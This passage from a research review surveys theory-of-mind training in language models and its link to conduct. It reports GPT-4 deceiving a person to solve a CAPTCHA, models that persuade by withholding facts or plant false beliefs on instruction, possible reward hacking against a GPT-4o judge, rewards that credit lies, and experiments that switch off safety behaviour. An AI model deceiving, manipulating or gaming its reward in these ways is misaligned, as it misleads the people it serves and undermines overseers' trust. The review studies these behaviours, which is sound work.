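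Sarangi and Salam did not test this rule, and Hi-ToM's longer stories make it less reliable. But the rule would explain why training on the hardest questions made the model worse at the easiest ones. The shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found would not explain this decline, because it uses the departure of the person named first, which also works for most first-order questions.

### Training on cleaner data

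Zhong and colleagues argue that earlier studies got discouraging results because they trained on benchmarks with shortcuts. Their audit had flagged all three benchmarks that Sarangi and Salam trained on, including both that Lu and colleagues used. They therefore trained Qwen2.5 models on OpenToM and other benchmarks that had passed the audit. The table shows scores on held-out OpenToM questions.

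| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 60.1% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 83.0% | 89.1% |

In the larger model, reinforcement learning with reasoning scored six points higher than supervised fine-tuning. Both methods averaged 95% on first-order questions. On second-order questions, reinforcement learning averaged 87.7% and supervised fine-tuning 77.3%, so writing out the reasoning seems to have helped most when the model had to track what one person thinks another believes.

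Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-5 to change a decisive detail in each story, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, and that of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. From these scores, the researchers calculated the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that stayed correct after the change:

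(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before

The figure is 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for supervised fine-tuning. Both models must have responded to the decisive detail in many stories, but the one trained with reinforcement learning did so more reliably.

About half of the trained model's real errors came from losing track of which person or object the question was about, for instance by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order. When Zhong and colleagues added an extra reward for correctly naming whose belief was in question at each level, the OpenToM score rose to 90.6%. In about 15% of the errors, the model reasoned correctly but picked the wrong option.

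### Does data quality explain the conflict?

Data quality probably explains part of the disagreement over which training method is better. Zhong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM, but when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, supervised fine-tuning scored higher (95.8% versus 94.3%). Lu and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning did as well or better on such data.

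The two studies also differed in learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. Lu and colleagues set it 20 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and Zhong and colleagues did the reverse. In each study, the method with the higher learning rate did better. The two methods often need different settings, so this does not make either comparison unfair, but it makes the six-point advantage on OpenToM less certain. The difference in learning rates cannot explain why the ranking of the methods changed within the study by Zhong and colleagues.

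Data quality may also affect reasoning collapse. Language-model judges rated the logical consistency of the reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before reinforcement learning on ExploreToM and 1 after it. After training on OpenToM, the rating was 8.3. On OpenToM, even the 3-billion-parameter model did much better with written reasoning than without it, so small models do not always learn to answer without reasoning. But Lu and colleagues found good reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on ExploreToM. They had removed its yes-or-no questions because far more answers were "yes" than "no", and this may have helped.

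Data quality explains much less about whether training produces a general ability. The model that scored 89.1% on OpenToM was trained on OpenToM, while the models that Sarangi and Salam tested on it were not. A fair comparison has to use benchmarks that were new to the model in both studies. The table makes this comparison for 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. An asterisk marks benchmarks with known shortcuts.

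| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM\* and ExploreToM\* | ToMi\* | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM\* and FANToM\* | OpenToM | 59.2% | 61.8% |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM\* | OpenToM | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM\* | Hi-ToM\* | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM\* | Hi-ToM\* | 43.6% | 35.3% |
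| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM\* | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |

Two studies found that training on ExploreToM lowers scores on Hi-ToM. The models may have become worse at reasoning about minds, or they may just have become less likely to use shortcuts, which Hi-ToM also has. The model that Sarangi and Salam trained on ExploreToM did not get worse on OpenToM, which supports the second explanation.

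Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points, the only gain from one clean benchmark to another. That is far less than the 43 points it added on OpenToM itself, and only slightly more than the best gain Sarangi and Salam found after training on flawed data. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM, by contrast, lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is more encouraging, although a model can do well on that benchmark by naming the last container mentioned.

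Zhong and colleagues report better results when the test differs less from the training data. After training only on first-order questions from OpenToM, their model scored 74.3% on second-order ones, up from 45.7% before training. The fully trained model performed about the same when OpenToM's stories were moved to hospitals, museums and airports. So the model had learned more than the wording of particular stories, but most of what it learned seems to apply only to similar kinds of stories.

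One missing experiment would isolate the effect of data quality. Researchers could train the same model with the same settings on equal numbers of questions from OpenToM and ExploreToM, then test both versions on ToMATO. If the version trained on OpenToM did much better, cleaner data would be part of the solution. If both barely improved, the problem would be that any single benchmark is too narrow to teach a general skill.

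### What remains untested in larger models

None of the models trained in these three studies had more than 7 billion parameters. Results at that size are a poor guide to the best current models, which have already had extensive reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other tasks. Such a model may gain little from training on stories about beliefs because it can already follow them. It might transfer what it learns more widely than a small model does. But it could also be better at finding shortcuts that no audit has detected, and its fluent reasoning could make those shortcuts harder to notice.

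*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models to write short if-then rules that link what a person perceives to what they will do. This addresses the gap that SimpleToM found between stating what someone knows and predicting what they will do. On four benchmarks, the method worked better than prompting, supervised fine-tuning or ordinary written reasoning. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers. These rules might be easier to check than other written output because a reader can quickly see whether a rule mentions what the person perceived, although the model may not be following the rule it writes.

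Zhong and colleagues stopped at second-order questions because every higher-order dataset they knew of had severe shortcuts, so training on deeper nesting requires better data. They also tested only how models answer questions, and acknowledge that a model may need to be judged by how it acts. In the inspection game, some models played better without predicting well. Conversely, a model trained to 89% on OpenToM might still waste its only message in EnactToM's shared house. Testing a large model on such joint tasks before and after training on stories without shortcuts would show whether it had learned anything it could use with a partner.

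## Whether better reasoning about minds leads to better conduct

A model that can work out what people believe and want could use that ability to help them or to exploit them. Training on theory of mind questions favours neither use, because it rewards only correct answers. Some researchers still expect that models will serve people better if they understand them better, while others try to train good conduct directly.

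### Helping people and using them

Better reasoning about minds could make a model more helpful, because people often explain badly what they want. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want a tax adviser, help with the form or an explanation of how filing works. A model that infers which of these they want can give a more useful answer. It could also leave out what the user already knows, or take a gentler tone with someone in distress. When several people write a document together, it could suggest that one of them soften a comment that would annoy the others. Moral judgements also depend on what people meant. For example, someone left off a friend's invitation list has less reason for a grudge if the friend forgot. A model that recognises that a user means harm also has grounds to refuse a request.

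Research on people supports part of this argument, since children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops. But Street also cites studies in which ringleader bullies had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the victims' defenders. A person can know how someone feels without caring, and lying well requires predicting what the listener will believe. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) likewise expects that greater theory of mind could help AI systems cooperate with people but also deceive and manipulate them. Street recalls a case in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, by claiming to be a human with a visual impairment.

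Better theory of mind would prevent some of the harms that Street lists and make others worse. It would help a model avoid mistaking a complaint about a boss for a wish to resign and sending a resignation email. But a model that gives voters only answers that fit their existing views, because it correctly predicts that they will like those answers, would just become better at pleasing them. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, want safety tests to measure theory of mind, partly to help tell whether deceptive behaviour reflects an intention or only learned patterns of text.

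### Persuasion by choosing what to reveal

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses persuasion to test whether models can act on what they infer about someone. The paper calls this ability planning theory of mind, a kind of functional theory of mind that involves using an understanding of a person's beliefs and desires to plan how to change what that person does.

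In the game MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader can withhold information but cannot make false statements.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target dislikes fast development, likes public trust and starts out preferring C. The persuader can win by revealing that A will slow development and C will speed it up. But if it also reveals that B will slow development and increase public trust, the target will choose B. All the games share this structure, so the persuader can win by revealing two particular facts but loses if it reveals everything.

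The target is a program that picks the best option according to its values and the information it has. It answers questions about both but gives no information unprompted. The persuader can see the target's information and values from the start in the revealed version of the game, but has to ask about them in the hidden version. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but did not reliably beat the 10% benchmark for chance in hidden ones. The 124 human participants won 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones.

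In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested the newer model o3 and replaced the program with human targets. In one experiment, they gave the targets values to act on and paid them for choosing well according to those values. In another, the targets followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader won. The human persuaders' scores against the program come from the 2025 study.

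| Target | Version | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against human targets, o3 significantly outperformed human persuaders only in the revealed games.

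o3 won only 6% of hidden games against the program, and a lack of questions does not explain this. It asked about 4.7 per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but it also revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people revealed 2.5. Moore and colleagues suspect that o3 has learned which cues go with which behaviour without a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce that behaviour. They accept that it may instead have trouble planning over several steps. A habit of giving full answers, which would be useful in most conversations, could also lower its score, but it cannot be the whole explanation because o3 withheld enough to win 65% of the revealed games.

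With human targets, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions in the hidden games with assigned values and still won about half of them. People may have volunteered what they knew and wanted. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two options looked equally good, whereas the program always kept its initial choice. The researchers calculated that if the program had made the choice after each of these conversations, o3 and the human persuaders would each have won only 2% of the games. So neither usually succeeded by carefully selecting facts, as the game was meant to require.

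A model can therefore influence people without good theory of mind, so a model's weak theory of mind does little to protect them. It is less certain whether knowing more about a person makes a model more persuasive. The jump from 43% to 94% is based on only 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones. The researchers had excluded targets whose first choice did not fit their values, which removed over half the games. When they relax this rule, the jump is no longer statistically significant.

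Winning at MindGames is also different from treating the target well. The game is designed so that a fully informed target would choose a different proposal from the one the persuader wants. In the experiment with assigned values, targets earned a dollar each time they made the best choice, and their bonuses averaged nine cents. Their bonuses were low because they lacked facts that the persuader had a reason to hold back, and the program would never have done better with the same facts. A persuader who wanted the best for the target could reveal everything without working out what the target knew, so understanding the other player is useful in this game mainly for steering them.

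### Changing beliefs without conversation

A model can also change what people believe by arranging what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) turned ExploreToM's stories into tasks that require this. The model gets a goal, such as making Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. One solution is to put the marble in the basket while Sally watches, send her away and then move the marble to the box. Some tasks involve second-order beliefs, and the hardest combine three goals.

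Six models attempted all 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. For every task, the models also answered questions about a story in which someone had achieved the goal. The table shows how four of the models did on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Achieved the goal | Answered every question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
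| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the four models on the questions but was by far the best at producing the beliefs. Scores on questions are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can manipulate what others believe. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform people, who scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with people is rough, because they used a click-and-drag display and Slater and colleagues included only those who had passed two simple practice tasks.

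People and models did better when the goal involved only true beliefs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the goal involved a false belief. Slater and colleagues call this a good sign for safety because it suggests models are better at informing than at deceiving. But false beliefs are harder to produce because the model has to hide something, and the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. The tasks also give no reason for wanting Sally to be wrong, and the characters go wherever the model sends them. The results show that GPT-5 can carry out a simple deception when told to, but not whether it would choose to deceive anyone.

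### Rewarding each remark in a conversation

If good conduct does not follow from understanding, developers can try to reward it directly. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used simulated dialogues in which two agents played roles, each with a private goal such as selling furniture for a good price. GPT-4o scored each agent in the finished dialogue on seven dimensions: achieving the goal, being believable, maintaining the relationship, seeking knowledge, keeping secrets, following social rules and gaining materially.

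A score for the whole dialogue does not show which remarks helped. GPT-4o therefore also judges how much each remark contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A remark's score on one dimension is

r = G · A

where G is the dialogue's score on that dimension and A is the remark's contribution. Yu and colleagues rescale these scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The final reward is the average of three of them:

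R = (R_goal + R_relationship + R_knowledge) / 3

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dialogue has a goal score of 8 and one remark's contribution to it is 0.5. The remark's goal score is then 4, which rescales to 0.5 if the remarks' goal scores range from 1 to 7. If its rescaled scores for relationship and knowledge are 1 and 0.3, its reward is the average of the three, 0.6. A friendly remark can therefore get a good reward even if it does little for the sale.

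One copy of Qwen2.5-7B learned to predict these rewards from only the conversation so far. Another copy first learned to imitate dialogues by GPT-4o, then trained with GRPO to make remarks that the first copy rated highly. On 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model averaged 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goal, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself.

GPT-4o both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. That would be reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Yu and colleagues reject this explanation because the gains held up with five different partners, five language-model judges and human raters. But human raters saw smaller gains, as these scores for achieving the goal show.

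| Training method | GPT-4o's score | Human raters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (SOTOPIA-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The new method scored 0.97 higher than the earlier one when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 0.48 higher with human judges. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward accounted for 0.60 of the increase in GPT-4o's scores and 0.09 of the increase in human scores. The training improved the model, but GPT-4o's scores seem to overstate the improvement, especially from the two added dimensions.

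A problem would remain even with a perfect judge, because the reward omits secrets and social rules. Across all 90 scenarios, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation alone to −0.61 after the full training, where 0 means that no secret got out. When the researchers gave the goal twice the weight of the other two dimensions, the score fell to −1.31. The score for following social rules also fell, from −0.06 after imitation to −0.28. Yu and colleagues observe that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. Under their reward, a successful lie would earn credit in the same way as a good argument, unless the lie damaged the relationship.

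In two tests for harmful side effects, the trained model answered moral questions about as well as the model that had only imitated GPT-4o, and it was less likely to write toxic text under ordinary instructions. Neither test shows whether it is honest when a lie would help it reach its goal.

### Giving credit for what a remark makes possible

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticise this way of scoring remarks because it is based only on how the conversation turned out. A good proposal may deserve credit for outcomes it made possible, even if the conversation later went badly. SAVOIR therefore keeps a selection S of an agent's remarks, with the partner's replies, and simulates how the dialogue might continue from there. The value of the selection, v(S), is the average score of these continuations.

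To divide credit among the remarks, SAVOIR uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group achieves together. For remark i out of n, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every selection S that leaves out remark i. The second bracket is what the remark adds to the selection. The first gives each selection a weight, so that the result is the average of what the remark adds over every order in which the remarks could join.

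Feng and colleagues give an example with three remarks, which can be added in six orders. The second remark adds 1.2 in each of the two orders where it comes first, 0.8 when it follows only the first remark, 1.0 when it follows only the third, and 0.6 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average, (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.9. The number of possible selections of remarks doubles with each extra remark, so SAVOIR estimates the values from at most 200 selections, with two simulated continuations for each.

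On the difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR scored 7.18 for achieving its goal. Feng and colleagues report this as a 7.5% improvement over Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 when they trained it themselves. But Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, which is 0.01 below SAVOIR's score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the partner, SAVOIR led by only 0.1.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20 in this comparison, below GPT-4o's 6.97, although it had done much better than GPT-4o at predicting and judging behaviour on SimpleToM. Feng and colleagues suggest that long deliberation may hinder social skill. However, GPT-4o was again the judge and may have given higher scores to conversation like its own.

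The Shapley value divides credit fairly between remarks, but it doesn't measure whether a remark is fair to the other person. Five human experts rated SAVOIR's replies at 4.06 out of 5 for how strategic they were, compared with 3.41 for Sotopia-RL, but a strategic reply may still be dishonest. In one dialogue, Mia wants to finish a video game level while Benjamin wants help with a speech. She offers to finish in five minutes and then write him a detailed outline. This remark gets the highest credit, although the dialogue ends before showing whether she keeps her promise.

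Feng and colleagues also give an example of SAVOIR rewarding honesty. A furniture seller admits that a dresser is missing a handle and says the detached handle is included. But the buyer had already mentioned the missing handle, so the seller had little to gain from hiding it. A better test would use a defect the buyer does not know about and could not discover before paying.

### Building in concern for others

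Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR both rely on GPT-4o to judge conversations. Other researchers hope to avoid an outside judge by changing how a model represents other people or by making those people's welfare the model's goal.

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues proposed one such method, self-other overlap, in 2024 as a way to make AI systems safer and more honest. Training makes a model's internal activity when it represents itself more similar to its activity when it represents someone else. For example, a model could process two sentences that differ only in whether the model or Bob is looking for a key. If the activity is h_self for the first sentence and h_other for the second, training could reduce the squared distance

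L = ‖h_self − h_other‖²

The method is meant to make deception harder, because a model that deceives Bob about the key has to treat what it knows differently from what it wants Bob to believe. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) accept that the method can produce behaviour that appears aligned, but object that it rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly identify which activity represents the model and which represents others.

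Too much overlap could also damage theory of mind. To pass the Sally-Anne task, a model has to distinguish the information it has from what Sally believes. A model that merged the two would be worse at deceiving Sally, but it would also fail to recognize that she needs to be told. Researchers should therefore test such a model on false-belief tasks as well as on honesty. This training doesn't rely on a judge that the model could learn to flatter, but a small distance between two patterns of activity doesn't show that the model treats people well.

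Kuhn and colleagues propose that an AI system use its own decision-making as a guide to recognising other agents and working out what they are trying to do. In their experiment, a system that started from an agent trained to collect food watched another agent head for the edge of a small grid, while a decoy moved at random. It learned to imitate the purposeful agent and came close to matching its performance. So far, the system only infers what the other agent is doing. Kuhn and colleagues eventually want it to act on a joint policy

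π_joint = f(π_self, π_other)

where each π is a way of choosing actions. Concern for the other agent would come entirely from f, which they have not yet specified. A version of f that gave the other agent's aims no weight would produce a system that understands others and ignores them.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, puts the concern into the goal itself. Hewson defines kindness as the motivation to maximise the rewards of every individual the model knows about. Written simply, the model should choose its actions to maximise

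Σⱼ E[Σₖ γᵏ Rⱼ(k)]

Here Rⱼ(k) is person j's reward after k more steps, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. In conversation, the model would swap the speakers' names, predict how the other person would reply and estimate how rewarding the exchange was for them. It would then train on that estimate.

More accurate theory of mind should improve conduct under this design, because the model's goal depends on what it infers about others. But the model would estimate other people's rewards by assuming they resemble its own, so it could mistake what it finds rewarding for what helps them. Even an accurate estimate could favour flattery over an unwelcome truth if people found the flattery more rewarding. Hewson has not tested the proposal and acknowledges that it could make models follow instructions less closely, which would require new safeguards.

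## What ordinary alignment training does to judgements about minds

Few chatbots are trained specifically to be kind, but nearly all are trained to refuse dangerous requests and to write answers that people prefer. This ordinary alignment training also seems to change how models judge minds, in ways developers probably did not intend.

### Rating the minds of cows, cars and chatbots

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026) studied mind attribution in three small, open, instruction-tuned models: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The same team extended the work in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (July 2026).

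The researchers adapted the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how readily people see minds in non-human things. Respondents rate, for example, to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions, a car has free will or the ocean has consciousness, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). Each model answered every question 100 times. The human comparison data came from 500 people in the United States who, in 2023, answered the questions about animals, chatbots, technology and nature.

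The researchers then switched off the safety behaviour, so that the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and asked the questions again. These are the July paper's averages for the three models.

| Whose mind | Human raters | Models with safety behaviour | Models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 |
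| Nature (mountains, wind) | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Humans | Not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 |
| The model itself | Not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 |

Turning off the models' safety behaviour significantly raised every rating except the one for humans. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models see less of a mind in themselves and in everything else that isn't human. But only the ratings of animals moved closer to people's when the safety behaviour was off. The models' ratings of chatbots, technology and nature went from within 0.2 points of people's average ratings to about two points above them.

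The averages also hide large differences between the models, as their ratings with safety behaviour on show.

| Whose mind | Human raters | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 6.23 | 3.02 | 2.92 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 5.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 4.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Nature | 2.36 | 5.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Llama rated animals almost exactly as people did, so the shortfall comes entirely from the two Gemma models. No model's rating of chatbots was close to the human rating. The average is close only because Llama rated chatbots far higher than people did and the two Gemma models rated them lower.

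Low ratings of animals could matter if they affect a model's advice, for instance to someone designing a fish farm. Kim and colleagues raise this concern, but they measured only ratings and beliefs.

### Theory of mind scores hardly change

In people, recognising one's own mental states is part of theory of mind, so training a model to deny having any might also make it worse at reasoning about those of others. The team tested this with Hi-ToM, SimpleToM and Street and colleagues' higher-order test. In the March paper, switching off safety behaviour changed scores by −4.2 percentage points on Hi-ToM, +0.8 on SimpleToM and +2.4 on the higher-order test. In July, the change was +0.2 on Hi-ToM and −1.4 on the higher-order test. None of the changes was significant.

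The Hi-ToM result from July is fairly precise, with a plausible range of about two points either way. The higher-order test has just 70 statements about minds, and its result is compatible with anything from a six-point loss to a three-point gain. Still, the ratings of animals rose by about 1.5 points out of 10 while the test scores barely moved. A model can evidently predict where a person with a false belief will look for an object, whether or not it says that fish have free will.

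This may not hold for every model. Kim and colleagues mention that when they began the project, suppressing claims of consciousness lowered theory of mind scores in the models they were using, but that this changed with newer releases. They give no figures for the older models.

### A vector for claiming to be conscious

The July paper also tested whether a model's claims about itself affect its other judgements. The team used 2,472 short texts, some in which an AI says it is conscious and others in which it denies this. They recorded a model's internal activity on each text and calculated the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

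v = (μ_affirm − μ_deny) / ‖μ_affirm − μ_deny‖

This is the consciousness vector. Steering adds a multiple of it to the model's activity x at one layer while the model writes:

x′ = x + c·v

The researchers chose the layer and the strength c for each model so that the model's ratings of its own mind would rise by two to seven points while its score on a general knowledge exam stayed within four points of normal. Because they chose settings that would produce the rise in self-ratings, from 2.17 to 7.04, the new finding is the other changes that came with it.

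The steered models rated almost everything near 7: animals at 7.54, nature at 6.99, chatbots at 6.95 and technology at 6.82. Human raters put animals 4.4 points above technology, compared with only 0.7 for the steered models. The vector may have made the models more inclined to agree or to give high numbers, rather than changing what they treat as having a mind. Asking the steered models whether a television has a physical property it plainly lacks would help distinguish between these explanations.

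Steering also lowered Hi-ToM scores by a significant 6.8 points, although Kim and colleagues conclude that theory of mind was intact. It made the models more credulous as well. Their average answer on whether vampires exist rose from 0.84 to 2.12, on a scale where 1 means "probably not" and 2 means "probably".

Kim and colleagues suspect that safety training lowers ratings of other minds partly by suppressing claims of consciousness, but they acknowledge that they have not shown this. One of their results suggests that ratings of other minds can rise without such claims. When they switched off Gemma-2-9B's safety behaviour, its rating of animals rose from 2.92 to 4.12, while its rating of its own consciousness rose only from 0 to 0.15. Its rating of itself as an agent also rose, to 3.37, so some other part of its self-description could still play a role.

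### Measuring the distance from human answers

The strongest evidence that steering made models more human-like comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The team used 95 of its questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. For each one, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

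KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of people who chose answer x and q(x) is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero if the two match exactly. It is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose.

One question asks whether there is life after death, and the only answers are yes and no. About 80.5% of people say yes, while the models with safety behaviour gave "yes" an average probability of 13.5%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

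0.805 × log(0.805/0.135) + 0.195 × log(0.195/0.865) = 1.15

| | Probability of "yes" | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Models with safety behaviour | 13.5% | 1.15 |
| Models without it | 46.5% | 0.24 |
| Models with the consciousness vector | 76.5% | 0.005 |
| A coin flip | 50% | 0.20 |

Over all 95 questions, the divergence fell by an average of 0.31 when the researchers switched off safety behaviour and 0.83 when they added the vector. But as the last row shows, a model can reduce its divergence just by becoming less sure of an unpopular answer. On this question, the models without safety behaviour were slightly further from people than a coin flip. The steered models were much closer to people, so lower certainty cannot fully explain their drop in divergence.

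Two details make the overall result harder to interpret. The biggest improvement was on "values", but that category has only five questions, four of which are about making sacrifices for a loved one. The prompt also let models choose a neutral option if they had reservations about answering. A cautious model is more likely to choose it, so some of the baseline's distance from people may reflect caution rather than different views.

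### Harmful side effects and intentions

Post-training also affects how models judge what someone intended. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman whose decision had a side effect. As *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) recounts, people were more likely to say he caused the side effect intentionally if it was harmful than if it was helpful. This is now called the Knobe effect.

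*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests for the Knobe effect in base models, which have had no post-training, and in fine-tuned versions of the same models. It uses 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths, from 0 to 10. The size of the effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

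| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The effect was much larger after fine-tuning in all six models. In an earlier study, people showed an effect of 3.15, but only 22 people took part and they rated only 20 of the scenarios. After fine-tuning, the effect was about half that size in the Llama and Mistral models and nearly twice that size in the largest Gemma model. More training towards human preferences therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match to human judgements.

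The base models may have been bad at giving ratings. Their averages were all between 3.5 and 5.6, whatever the side effect. Fine-tuning teaches models to answer the question they are asked, which could reveal a tendency they had already learned from human writing. Raimondi and colleagues similarly think that fine-tuning amplified a difference already latent in the base models. If base models also failed to rate obviously deliberate acts above obvious accidents, their lack of a Knobe effect would be little evidence that they lacked the tendency.

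### Tracing the effect to layers

To find where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues first compared each layer's average activity on the harmful and beneficial scenarios. In the fine-tuned models, the difference was concentrated in the middle and later layers. The base models showed little difference in any layer, although they received the same text.

The team then used activation patching, copying the base version's activity on each scenario into the fine-tuned version, one layer at a time. Patching the most effective layer in each model reduced the Knobe effect from 1.60 to 0 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

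The researchers describe this as a change to a single layer, but swapping the activity at layer 15 replaces the combined result of all the layers up to that point, so the fine-tuned model contributes only the later layers. The experiment shows that those later layers do not produce the effect from the base model's activity, but it does not show that the effect is stored in layer 15.

Raimondi and colleagues also report that the swap lowered scores on four general benchmarks by about one point on average. Mistral lost almost ten points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, but gains on other benchmarks offset this loss in the average.

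### Switching off training and never having it

A model with its safety behaviour removed is only a stand-in for one that never had safety training, because it keeps everything else it learned in post-training. Comparing the instruction-tuned model with its base model would be more direct, but Kim and colleagues did this only for Llama's internal activity. After instruction tuning, the activity associated with attributing minds to non-human things was slightly more similar to the activity associated with complying with harmful requests. The activity for correct theory of mind answers and for statements about physical properties, such as a robot's durability, showed no such change.

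However, Llama is the model that already rated animals as people do. The researchers did not compare the Gemma models in this way because they lacked the base versions. Raimondi and colleagues tested base versions of both, so someone could now ask those versions about animals directly.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) directly compared what a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 said about itself after each stage of its training. When asked plain questions about its inner life, the base model claimed to have one in 30% of its responses. The share fell to 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 12% after training on people's preferences and 8% in the final version.

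Šekrst also searched the training text and found the phrase "as an AI language model" about 2,660 times per billion tokens in the fine-tuning examples, compared with 0.28 times in a close substitute for the original training text. This complicates the claim by Kim and colleagues that training against malicious use changed mind attribution by accident. Their evidence is that the harmful requests they used to study the safety behaviour hardly ever treated the AI as having a mind. But they chose those requests themselves, and developers may have trained the models separately to deny being conscious. The lower ratings of animals could still be an accident of that training.

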